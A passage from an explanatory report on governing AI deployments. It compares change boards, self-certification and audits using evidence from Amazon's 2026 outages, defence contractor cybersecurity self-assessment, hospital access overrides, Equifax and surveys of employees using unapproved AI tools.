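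Other differences between the firms could also explain their results. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that changes succeeded more often at firms with smaller, more frequent releases and less old technology. Firms that managed risk continuously also did better than those that considered it only occasionally. The finding on release size agrees with DORA's and is more convincing because it comes from records of actual changes. It suggests that an AI team should expand an agent's permissions in small steps, although each step then needs some kind of check.

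### What a high approval rate means

Osborne Clarke, another law firm, read the FCA's figures as a sign that boards tended towards "rubber-stamping" changes. Most firms had told the regulator they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, but Osborne Clarke thought they were probably overrating themselves. The FCA was more cautious, questioning how effective the boards were and suggesting that they might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on whether changes were safe.

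A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a board is failing to catch harmful changes, because a good board will approve nearly everything if nearly everything is sound. Suppose 5% of major changes would cause an incident. A board that rejects exactly those changes approves 95%, and so does a board that rejects 5% at random, but the second board stops only about 5% of the harmful changes.

The approval rate and the incident rate together, though, do limit the share of bad changes a board can be catching by rejecting them. Suppose a board rejects 100 of 1,000 major changes, every rejection is correct, and 3.8% of the changes it approves cause incidents. It stops 100 bad changes and lets through about 34, so it catches about 75% of them. With the same incident rate, a board that approves more than 90% of changes must be catching a smaller share this way. A board that approves 96% could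 be catching about half, which would still be very useful.

Boards can also prevent failures without rejecting any changes. A member's question may lead the team to fix a fault, or the team may test more carefully because it expects questions. Defenders of ethics committees make a similar argument about researchers. Teams may also drop weak proposals before the board sees them, and the board may approve a change on condition that the team can undo it.

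A busy board that never rejects anything is harder to defend. The FCA counted about 2,600 incidents from major changes. At an incident rate of 3.8%, that implies about 68,000 major changes, or more than 2,000 per firm. If one board reviewed all of a typical firm's major changes at weekly two-hour meetings, it would have less than three minutes for each. More than 80 of the changes it approved in a year would cause incidents. Some of those faults would have been impossible to foresee, but probably not all of them.

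A board can notice in three minutes that two teams plan to change the same system on the same night. This check may be valuable, but it wouldn't show up in the approval rate, because the board would move one change to another night and then approve both. But a board that only coordinates changes doesn't need the power to refuse them. Under self-certification, a register of the systems each AI agent can access might provide much of the same coordination.

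The workshop participants suggested choosing board members more carefully so that they check changes thoroughly. A firm could test whether that works by sending a random half of its major changes to the board and letting the other half go ahead with peer review alone. If the board halves the incident rate, from 7.6% to 3.8%, about 600 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An average firm in the FCA's sample makes that many major changes in about six months, so this trial would be far more practical than a trial of ethics review.

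An AI approval office would find such a trial harder to run. Many of the harms it cares about don't cause outages, so someone would have to inspect the agents in both groups. The office would also be reluctant to let the most dangerous requests skip review. It could start with moderate-risk requests, but the results might not apply to an agent that can move large sums of money.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

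In March 2026, a dispute over outages at Amazon raised the question of whether changes made with AI need extra approval. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's website had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of the checkout.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off changes they had made with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

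Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the problem to its own systems, which had let an engineer's mistake affect more of the site than it should have.

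Other documents make the denial harder to assess. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and Roytburg reports that Amazon had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one. Managers may have wanted to hide the link, or they may have found that it was wrong. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as announcing "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the most important retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures were to last 90 days.

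Amazon's denial and the reports of extra friction could both be true. If the new checks applied to every change to those 335 systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon would have tightened its controls without creating a rule about AI. Checks based on how much damage a system can do would also be easier to enforce than checks based on AI use, because everyone knows which system a change affects.

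The sign-off rule that the Financial Times described would have been harder to enforce. Reviewers can't reliably tell from code whether AI helped write it, so the rule would have relied on engineers to disclose AI use, and an engineer in a hurry could have avoided the second signature by not disclosing it. If Amazon's account is right, a rule that covered only AI-written code also wouldn't have applied to the one incident that involved AI, because the engineer had acted on an AI tool's advice rather than used AI-written code.

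The rule would have been peer review if the senior engineer worked closely with the author of the change, and closer to central approval if the engineer worked in another department. Amazon had already made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident in its cloud business, which the Financial Times had also linked to AI. It did so even though it blamed that incident on a misconfigured access role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

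## Audits of security exceptions and self-attested compliance

The sign-off rule that the Financial Times described at Amazon would have relied on engineers to say when they had used AI. Many information security rules also rely on self-reporting, and auditors have sometimes checked the reports. The most useful records come from the US defence industry, where companies reported on their own cybersecurity for eight years. Hospital access logs and the investigation of a large data breach add evidence about what happens when declarations or known faults accumulate.

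### The life of a security exception

Suppose the retailer's warehouse prints its labels from an old computer that can't take security updates, but company rules require every computer to have them within 30 days. The warehouse manager requests a security exception. In the request, the manager names the rule and the computer, explains why the warehouse can't comply, and proposes another way to limit the risk, such as disconnecting the computer from the internet. A security analyst estimates what an attacker could do with the computer. Someone senior enough to accept the risk then signs the exception, which is given an end date, perhaps a year away.

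By that date, the warehouse should have replaced the computer. If it hasn't, the manager asks for a renewal, which is easier to approve than the original request because nothing has gone wrong yet and a refusal would stop label printing. The analyst may copy the old reasons. But the person who accepted the risk may have left the company, and a technician may have reconnected the computer to the internet to fix a printer. The company would then be renewing an exception based on a safeguard that no longer exists.

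Organisations rarely publish how many exceptions they have open, how old those are or how often they renew them. The renewal rate greatly affects how many are open. If a company grants 120 one-year exceptions a year and renews none, it has 120 open at any time. If it renews 80%, the number rises to about 400 after five years and eventually approaches 600, of which 64% are more than two years old. The security office must consider 600 renewals a year as well as 120 new requests, so it has little time to question any of them.

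The combined risk grows with the number of exceptions, even if each looks reasonable, and someone who approves requests one at a time won't see the total. If each exception has a 0.1% chance of leading to a break-in in a given year, 120 exceptions carry an 11% chance of at least one break-in, and 600 carry a 45% chance.

An AI office could easily build up a similar backlog. It might let the refund agent use real customer data for a three-month pilot, then extend the pilot because the service team now depends on the agent. For an end date to help, the agent must lose its access on that date unless someone makes a new case for keeping it.

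### Overriding access limits in hospitals

Hospitals limit which patient records each member of staff can open, but they can't predict who will need which record. For example, a patient may arrive unconscious in a department that has never treated them. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the limit by stating a reason, which works like a self-certification gate. The record opens at once, and the system logs the reason for a later audit.

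Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed logs from a Norwegian hospital system that let staff override access controls. They concluded that staff did so too often and too widely for the overrides to count as exceptions. The log's huge size also made it harder to audit.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 overrides a day and an auditor needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 83 hours a day, the work of about 11 full-time auditors. If the hospital checks a random 20 a day and one override in 1,000 is snooping by staff, the auditors will see a case about once every 50 days. Even then, they might not recognise it, because a nurse who looks up a neighbour can enter "treatment" as the reason, just as a nurse on the ward would.

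Staff probably had good reasons for many of the overrides, so a high number doesn't mean that they were mostly snooping. It may mean that the ordinary access rules were too strict for the way the hospital worked. If staff override the limit every time a patient changes wards, the hospital could grant access automatically with each transfer. Software could compare the remaining overrides with appointments and referrals, so auditors could focus on those with no obvious link to the patient's care.

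Organizations with a legal duty to audit can still have more overrides than they can check. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, says in *Systematic follow-ups of logs* that all care providers must check their logs systematically. A hospital with too many overrides would still have to reduce them or choose carefully which ones to check.

### Defence contractors who assessed themselves

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, which often hold sensitive information about what they supply. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that a company with non-public information about a government contract must meet 15 basic security requirements. A company with "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, must meet 110, covering matters such as staff training and two-factor authentication.

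The 110 cybersecurity requirements for defense contractors have applied since 2017. For eight years the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

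If those ten were a random sample, the true share of contractors in violation would probably be at least 69%. But a company is in violation if it misses even one of the 110 requirements. A company with a 98% chance of meeting each requirement has only an 11% chance of meeting them all, if the chances are independent. Nearly every contractor could therefore be in violation with only two or three gaps each, and the number of contractors in violation doesn't show how dangerous their gaps were.

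A contractor can violate the standard and still honestly report its low score. The inspector general's findings are good evidence that self-reporting failed to bring companies up to the standard, but weaker evidence of how many companies made false declarations, or how many did so on purpose.

### Outside assessment for some contracts

The department responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020. CMMC mainly changed who checks the existing requirements. After companies complained about its cost and complexity, the department simplified it, and the final 2024 version had three risk tiers.

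| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for critical programmes | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

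At all three levels, the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. Under the original plan, a company that needed an outside certificate could not win the contract without one, so the certificate requirement was a form of central approval.

The contractor pays the outside assessor, as plants in the Gujarat pollution trial paid their auditors under the old rules. Government assessors inspect the assessment organisations, but they check the security of the organisations' computers, not whether their verdicts on contractors are right.

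Contracts began to require self-assessment in November 2025 and were due to require outside assessment a year later. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If a tenth of the 200,000 companies needed a certificate every three years, each assessment organisation would have to complete about 72 assessments a year. According to PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, about 1,600 Level 2 certificates had been issued by June 2026.

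Officials could ask a senior acquisition executive to waive the CMMC requirement if it might reduce competition for a contract or delay an urgently needed capability. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme without fixing the shortage of assessors. CSIS thinks outside assessment might have required many waivers. An AI office with too few reviewers would be similarly tempted to approve requests without proper review.

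### What certification costs

In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. CSIS cites a later estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessors. Most of the rest would cover the company's own work preparing documents and taking part in the assessment. An organisation that audits AI declarations could therefore save more by making evidence easy to collect than by finding cheaper auditors. The refund agent's team, for example, could have its test software save the results automatically.

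Neither estimate includes the cost of meeting the security requirements. The U.S. Small Business Administration puts the total at up to about $594,000. That figure is a poor measure of the burden of outside assessment, because contractors with controlled information were already supposed to meet the requirements from 2017. A company that finds it must spend hundreds of thousands of dollars before an assessor arrives probably overstated its compliance in earlier declarations, or it admitted the gaps and didn't fix them.

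Some of the burden was unnecessary, though. Large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not involve controlled information, in case they received some later. A company bidding for its first defence contract might also have to pay for new systems and an assessment before knowing whether it would win. Some good suppliers may have stayed away as a result. They would have been wrongly blocked, but there is no reliable count of them.

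### The retreat to self-assessment

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended outside assessment before it became widespread. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the bureaucracy was driving small businesses away (Air University, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). In the suspension memo, Davies called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*).

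The later CMMC phases, due in 2027 and 2028, are also on hold, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). Contracting officers must remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The Department of War, as the department now calls itself, says on its website that CMMC may require only self-assessments for now. The government will still assess some companies itself.

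The surviving rules let a company that assesses itself at Level 2 temporarily leave certain security gaps open if it has a plan to close them within 180 days. The company also carries out the assessment that confirms it has closed them. At Level 1, it may leave no gaps open. The yearly affirmation has a firmer deadline, because a Level 2 assessment lapses if the company fails to affirm.

The department's request for industry comments on the programme drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence that most contractors oppose outside assessment, because DefenseScoop quotes Davies as saying that some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance. The request also told respondents in advance that its aim was to "definitively reduce compliance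 and cost burdens", as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy.

The comments may not support the department's case about cost either. *CMMC Pause*, an account by the security firm Hive Systems of Federal News Network's reporting, describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection, and some complained about the price of outside assessment. A company that assesses itself still has to pay for licences and work out what to protect, so dropping the outside assessment removes only part of the cost.

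Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued for improving the programme rather than loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. It calls the use of private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy".

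Davies also objected that the programme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, and it would apply more strongly to AI agents, whose permissions can change in a week. But self-assessment every three years is just as infrequent, so the pause does not solve the problem.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a departmental task force had outlined short-term and medium-term changes. According to Hive Systems, the changes include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of outside assessment. The department had not approved these options by the end of October.

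Contractors seem unsure of their own declarations. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores have reached a record high even as contractors doubt them. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath that found a similar gap. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors worry. But rising scores alone don't show that security has improved, because contractors score themselves.

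### When a false certification leads to court

The main legal threat to contractors who make false declarations is the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money, often several times its loss, from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, so employees who know that a declaration is false have a financial reason to come forward.

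Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with Georgia Tech Research Corporation. It says liability came from false certification, whether or not a breach followed.

These settlements would deter some companies much better than others. Suppose a company could save $594,000 by falsely certifying that it meets the requirements. By the simple deterrence formula, a $4.6 million penalty makes the lie unprofitable if the chance of detection is above 13%. With an $875,000 penalty, the chance has to exceed 68%. A company that is caught would also face legal fees and lost contracts, but a small company with few employees who understand its security may still think it unlikely that anyone will find out.

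Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a newsletter for contractors, puts cybersecurity settlements under the act at $52 million in the previous fiscal year. That figure shows that the government enforces the law, but not how many false certifications it misses. Investigators mostly follow up on tips and suspicions, whereas a random audit would estimate the overall rate of false certification.

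The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes senior officials' yearly affirmations as the government's primary enforcement mechanism during the pause. Ramish and Prince expect contractors' own statements to attract more scrutiny now that no outside assessor checks them. The pause may therefore make certification cheaper but increase the risk for anyone who signs carelessly. Some executives will probably ask for better evidence before they sign, and others will probably hire an outside assessor anyway.

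### The signature on government software

Software suppliers to the US government faced a lighter requirement. In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a declaration from suppliers that they followed certain secure development practices. Agencies needed the declaration before they could use certain outside suppliers' software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The government approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

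OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said that the policy did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies may now set their own requirements and can still use the form.

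The decision was not a complete surprise, because the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reported dismay among experts.

Steve Lipner of SAFECode, a software industry group, disputed that the form was much of a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard and produce records of doing so in the course of its work. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of that standard's practices. A less mature supplier might find the form much harder to sign truthfully, but agencies would most want to identify such suppliers.

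OMB was right to call the process unproven, in that nobody had shown that it made software safer. But the government had used the standard form for less than two years, and the lack of evidence did not mean that the process was ineffective. To test whether it worked, agencies could have asked a random sample of suppliers for the records behind their signatures and compared the results with later security flaws.

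Removing a common form can also add to the burden on suppliers. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the new ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for them. If ten agencies each write their own questionnaire, a supplier may spend more time on declarations than before. A company could have the same problem if each division writes its own AI form, though a payroll department and a warehouse may well need some different questions.

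The government's two decisions in 2026 are hard to reconcile. In January it dropped a mandatory self-declaration for software because the process was unproven, but in July it fell back on self-declaration for defence contractors, although its own auditors had found serious weaknesses there. Both decisions seem intended to reduce the burden on suppliers, and neither was based on measurements comparing how many security failures each kind of control prevents.

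### What Equifax knew about its missing patches

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on more than 140 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company. They got in through a known software flaw for which a patch was available. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* that the company had known about weaknesses in its security for years.

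Equifax had no separate written policy on patching until 2015, according to a passage quoted in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Rips Into Equifax* (Dissent, 2019). After adopting one, it audited its systems and found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities with overdue patches. SecurityWeek adds that over 1,000 of these were on external-facing systems. The audit also found that the company patched too slowly and lacked a complete inventory of its IT equipment.

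Without an inventory, a manager could truthfully declare that a team had patched every machine it knew about and still leave the company exposed. An auditor who checked a random sample of listed machines would miss the unlisted ones too. A register of AI agents has the same weakness if it lists only the agents that teams chose to declare.

The 2015 audit found the problem two years before the breach, but Equifax failed to deal with the weaknesses properly, and it fixed the flaw that the attackers used only months after the flaw became public. An accurate audit can fail to prevent a breach if nobody has to act on its findings by a deadline. We can't infer from one breach how often companies ignore their audits, since investigators study the companies where something went badly wrong.

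### Conditions that make a declaration worth more

None of these records compares similar declarations with and without a particular safeguard, so they don't show exactly how much each safeguard adds. They do show that some are not enough on their own. For example, the defence requirements were fairly specific, yet all ten contractors reviewed in 2022 fell short of them.

Specific questions still matter, because an auditor can check the answers. When the team signs, it should attach evidence, such as a screenshot of the refund limit and the results of the hostile email tests. This helps the team notice honest mistakes, and an auditor won't have to reconstruct what happened months afterward. A team can still forge a test report, but that takes more effort and is harder to excuse than ticking the wrong box.

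An expiry date is most useful when the declaration lapses by default, as a defence contractor's Level 2 self-assessment does if nobody affirms it. An AI agent's declaration should also lapse whenever the agent's permissions change. Before renewing a declaration, the team should have to check the evidence again, because otherwise they may just copy last year's answers.

Of these safeguards, audits have the strongest evidence, mainly from the Gujarat trial, although it tested repeat measurements only in combination with other measures. The defence reviews and the Equifax audit also found problems that declarations had left in place. To be useful, an audit programme must cover few enough cases to check properly, choose some of them at random, and have the power to switch off an agent whose declaration is false.

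Requiring a named person to sign plausibly helps, but this is less well tested. Defence contractors must have a senior official affirm compliance, and the False Claims Act gives that affirmation legal weight, but no study has isolated the effect of the signature. It probably works best when the signer can delay the launch and pay for repairs. If a junior analyst signs for the refund agent because the head of customer service is too busy, the company will know whom to blame, but the analyst may have been unable to fix the problem.

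## Surveys of how people get around AI approval

Most evidence about AI use that no committee or auditor reviews comes from surveys. Unapproved use is clearly common, but few surveys measure its share of all AI use, and none can show whether slow approval causes it.

### Unapproved tools, unapproved uses and unreviewed agents

Headlines about "shadow AI" often group together three kinds of behaviour. An employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot that the company never approved. A manager might use an approved chatbot for a purpose the approval doesn't cover, such as ranking job applicants. A team might connect an agent to live systems without a security review, which can usually do the most damage of the three.

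The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, asking separately about unapproved AI tools and unapproved uses of AI. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in November in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The sponsor appears to be Avanade, an IT consultancy whose chief executive commented on the findings. Of those surveyed, 31% said unapproved tools were in use, and 32% believed that people used AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of. Some of the second group may have been thinking of unapproved tools too, and managers can't report use that their staff hide from them.

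Employees often report more, though the figures depend heavily on the wording. A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees found that 59% used AI tools their company had not formally approved (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*). A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations in 12 countries found that up to a third used AI without IT oversight (Human Resources Director, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). In a Pollfish survey of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% used "personally sourced" AI tools for work (Human Resources Director, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

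A personally sourced tool may be permitted. For example, a North Carolina official who uses a public chatbot within the state's rules would count towards a figure like the 76% without having bypassed any controls.

There is less evidence on agents. The security vendor BlackFog found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT approval, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Such a tool could be an agent with access to customer records or a plug-in that reads one person's calendar. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites another vendor's inspection of nearly 10,000 developer environments. About half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that lets an AI agent use other software or data. The vendor found such servers missing from companies' central inventories, but the figure of one half also counts approved servers.

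### The largest academic survey

The best academic figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. KPMG sells advice on AI, but Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the university designed the survey and analysed the results. They used online research panels chosen to represent each country, and collected answers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The sample was more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

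The survey asked employees how often they had done certain things at work, including "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Of the employees who answered, 13% chose "rarely" and 31% chose "sometimes" or more often, which together make the widely quoted 44%. Almost half (48%) had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

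This question covers both unapproved tools and unapproved uses, so the 44% can't be divided between them. It also predates most of the agents that companies now run. Gillespie and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, because people tend to understate bad behaviour even in an anonymous survey.

### Counting people, companies and uses

The most quoted figure on bypassed governance comes from a survey that EY (2026) released in September. In October, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The survey sampled 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). With a sample that small, sampling error could move the figure by about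 7 percentage points either way.

According to Neely, the 47% acknowledged that a bypass had happened "at some point", so a company that skipped its process once counts the same as one that always skips it. If each company deployed 50 AI systems and each deployment had a 1.3% chance of bypassing the process, about 48% of companies would have at least one bypass, even though nearly 99% of deployments followed the process.

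The Melbourne figure has a similar problem because it counts people rather than uses. If 44% of employees break the rules, but only in a tenth of their AI use, and everyone uses AI equally often, then about 4% of all use breaks the rules. In the earlier worked example, the committee did worse than unaudited self-certification once staff bypassed it for about 41% of uses. Neither the 44% nor the 47% is comparable with that threshold.

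EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, based on its Technology Pulse Poll of 500 US technology executives. This comes closer to a rate of bypassing approval because it is a share of projects. But the executives presumably estimated the share rather than counting projects, and an unapproved initiative bypassed approval only if the company required it.

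### Whether slow approval causes bypass

Measured approval times are hard to find, although complaints about delay are common. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of decision-makers said AI initiatives needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. A OneTrust survey found that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative for 96% of respondents, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. OneTrust sells governance software, and its figure would include respondents who had only one initiative briefly delayed.

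In the Vanson Bourne survey, 91% of respondents who wanted faster authorisation also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. The figure for all respondents was 87%, which implies only about 60% among those who did not ask for faster authorisation. Some of this gap may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement, but many managers could sensibly want a process that is both faster and better.

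*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) gives the most detailed account of delay, based on interviews with 17 leaders at a global financial company, called FinCo in the paper. FinCo's regional committees considered low- and medium-risk AI proposals once a month, and a corporate committee considered high-risk ones once a quarter. A prototype of a low-risk agent that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

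In the simple queueing model, a monthly meeting adds only about two weeks to the average request, so most of the six months must have had other causes. FinCo's committees had more proposals than they could handle. Teams also had to satisfy the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture departments, which had each written their own criteria.

Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who were making no progress with the official process. The leaders said unapproved use became more widespread than it had been before the committees existed. FinCo's board then ordered a redesign.

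FinCo is good evidence that delay can lead people to bypass an approval process, because its leaders saw this happen and had little reason to invent a failure of their own. It is weaker evidence of how much delay matters. Staff started using unapproved tools in late 2022, before the committee existed. AI tools also improved greatly over the following years, so unapproved use might have grown even if approval had been quick. Van der Meulen and colleagues relied on interviews rather than network logs that would show how use changed over time.

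Amazon Web Services (AWS) heard similar accounts in interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. It concluded that some teams stop asking for permission if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. AWS sells the computing that those experiments run on, so it gains when companies approve them faster. Rader and Brownstein (2026) make the same argument about hospitals in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*. They think doctors adopt AI tools faster than anyone can evaluate them. Their paper is a commentary, though, and they work for a hospital's innovation group.

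When people bypass approval, that can also lead to a slower approval process, much as failed software releases can lead firms to add change boards. FinCo set up its committees after its first wave of unapproved experiments.

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 33% of employees whose employer had no AI policy reported breaking policies or guidelines, as did 38% of those who weren't sure whether there was one. Both figures are below the overall 44%, so rule-breaking must have been more common among employees who knew of a policy. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective. But it is hard to break a policy that doesn't exist, so the same pattern would appear even if policies made everyone more careful.

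### Ignorance, better tools and pressure

Many employees don't know the rules for using AI. In the Pollfish survey, only 21% had clear AI guidelines for their own role. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* found that 92% of responding American medical trainees were unaware or unsure of their medical school's AI policies, but only 49 of the 347 trainees responded, so the true figure could be quite different.

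But ignorance can't explain all use of unapproved tools. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes a survey by PagerDuty, an IT operations company, in which two-thirds of office workers had used AI tools they believed their employer banned. The share was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 people and 60% at smaller ones. A third of AI users said they would avoid telling their managers. The recruiter SThree found that 81% of UK tech workers understood the dangers of unapproved tools, while 50% used them every week (TechRound).

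Another explanation is that the unapproved tool is better, or the only one available. More than half of the employees in the Pollfish survey said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors, some of whom used ChatGPT for patient letters, research and second opinions on rare cases. The doctors described filling gaps in their official systems. The questionnaire didn't ask about unauthorised tools, so it didn't prompt them to justify using one. But it excluded doctors who didn't use AI, and it dates from the winter of 2023–24.

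*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some used generative AI covertly at companies that had banned it. They did not want to give up productivity that mattered especially to them because of their disability. A faster approval process would not have helped them, because their employers had already decided to ban the tools.

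Managers may also encourage staff to bypass approval, either openly or by ignoring it when they do. One participant in that study had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use when they seemed to use it responsibly. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. The bypasses counted in EY's 47% figure were meant to meet a deployment deadline, and 85% of the technology leaders in its earlier poll put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

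Deadline pressure and slow approval are hard to separate, because a month's wait matters only to a team that needs the tool sooner. SThree found that 39% of its UK respondents relied on unauthorised tools to work faster, and 17% said they would struggle to meet deadlines without them. Those respondents could have been impatient with a committee, facing an unreasonable deadline or using an approved tool that didn't work very well. A software engineer quoted in the BBC's *Why employees smuggle AI into work* said, "It's easier to get forgiveness than permission", which could be true even if permission took only a day.

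The choice between self-certification and central approval depends heavily on why staff bypass approval. If they bypass a committee mainly because it is slow, self-certification should bring many of them back into the process. If they don't know the rules, they won't know about the declaration form either. If their manager wants a refund agent running by Friday, they may stop bypassing the process but falsely declare that they ran the required tests. If the best tool fails the company's conditions, an honest team can't use it under either system.

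### When the employer supplies a tool

There is little evidence on how well supplying an approved tool reduces unapproved use. FinCo built FinGPT, an internal chatbot that blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal details, but employees needed permission from both the legal team and an AI committee to open it. FinCo's experience shows that a safe tool doesn't end unapproved use if staff can't easily get access to it, but it doesn't show what would have happened with easier access.

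Official and unofficial tools coexist. Canale and Soulis quote the Melbourne survey's finding that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These figures total 112%, so at least 12% used both. Fortune (2025) reports a study by MIT's Project NANDA in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees at over 90% used personal AI tools for work. If both figures describe the same companies, at least three-quarters of those with a subscription also had employees using personal tools. The study drew on 52 organisations and 153 senior leaders, and one employee using personal tools would be enough to count a company in the 90%.

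Official tools may still reduce unapproved use. Even if they had halved it at every one of these companies, the surveys would still have found some. To measure the effect, a company would have to record unapproved use before and after it gave employees access to an official tool, preferably with some departments getting access later than others. No published study seems to have done this for a new tool or for a shorter approval process.

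### How far to trust the figures

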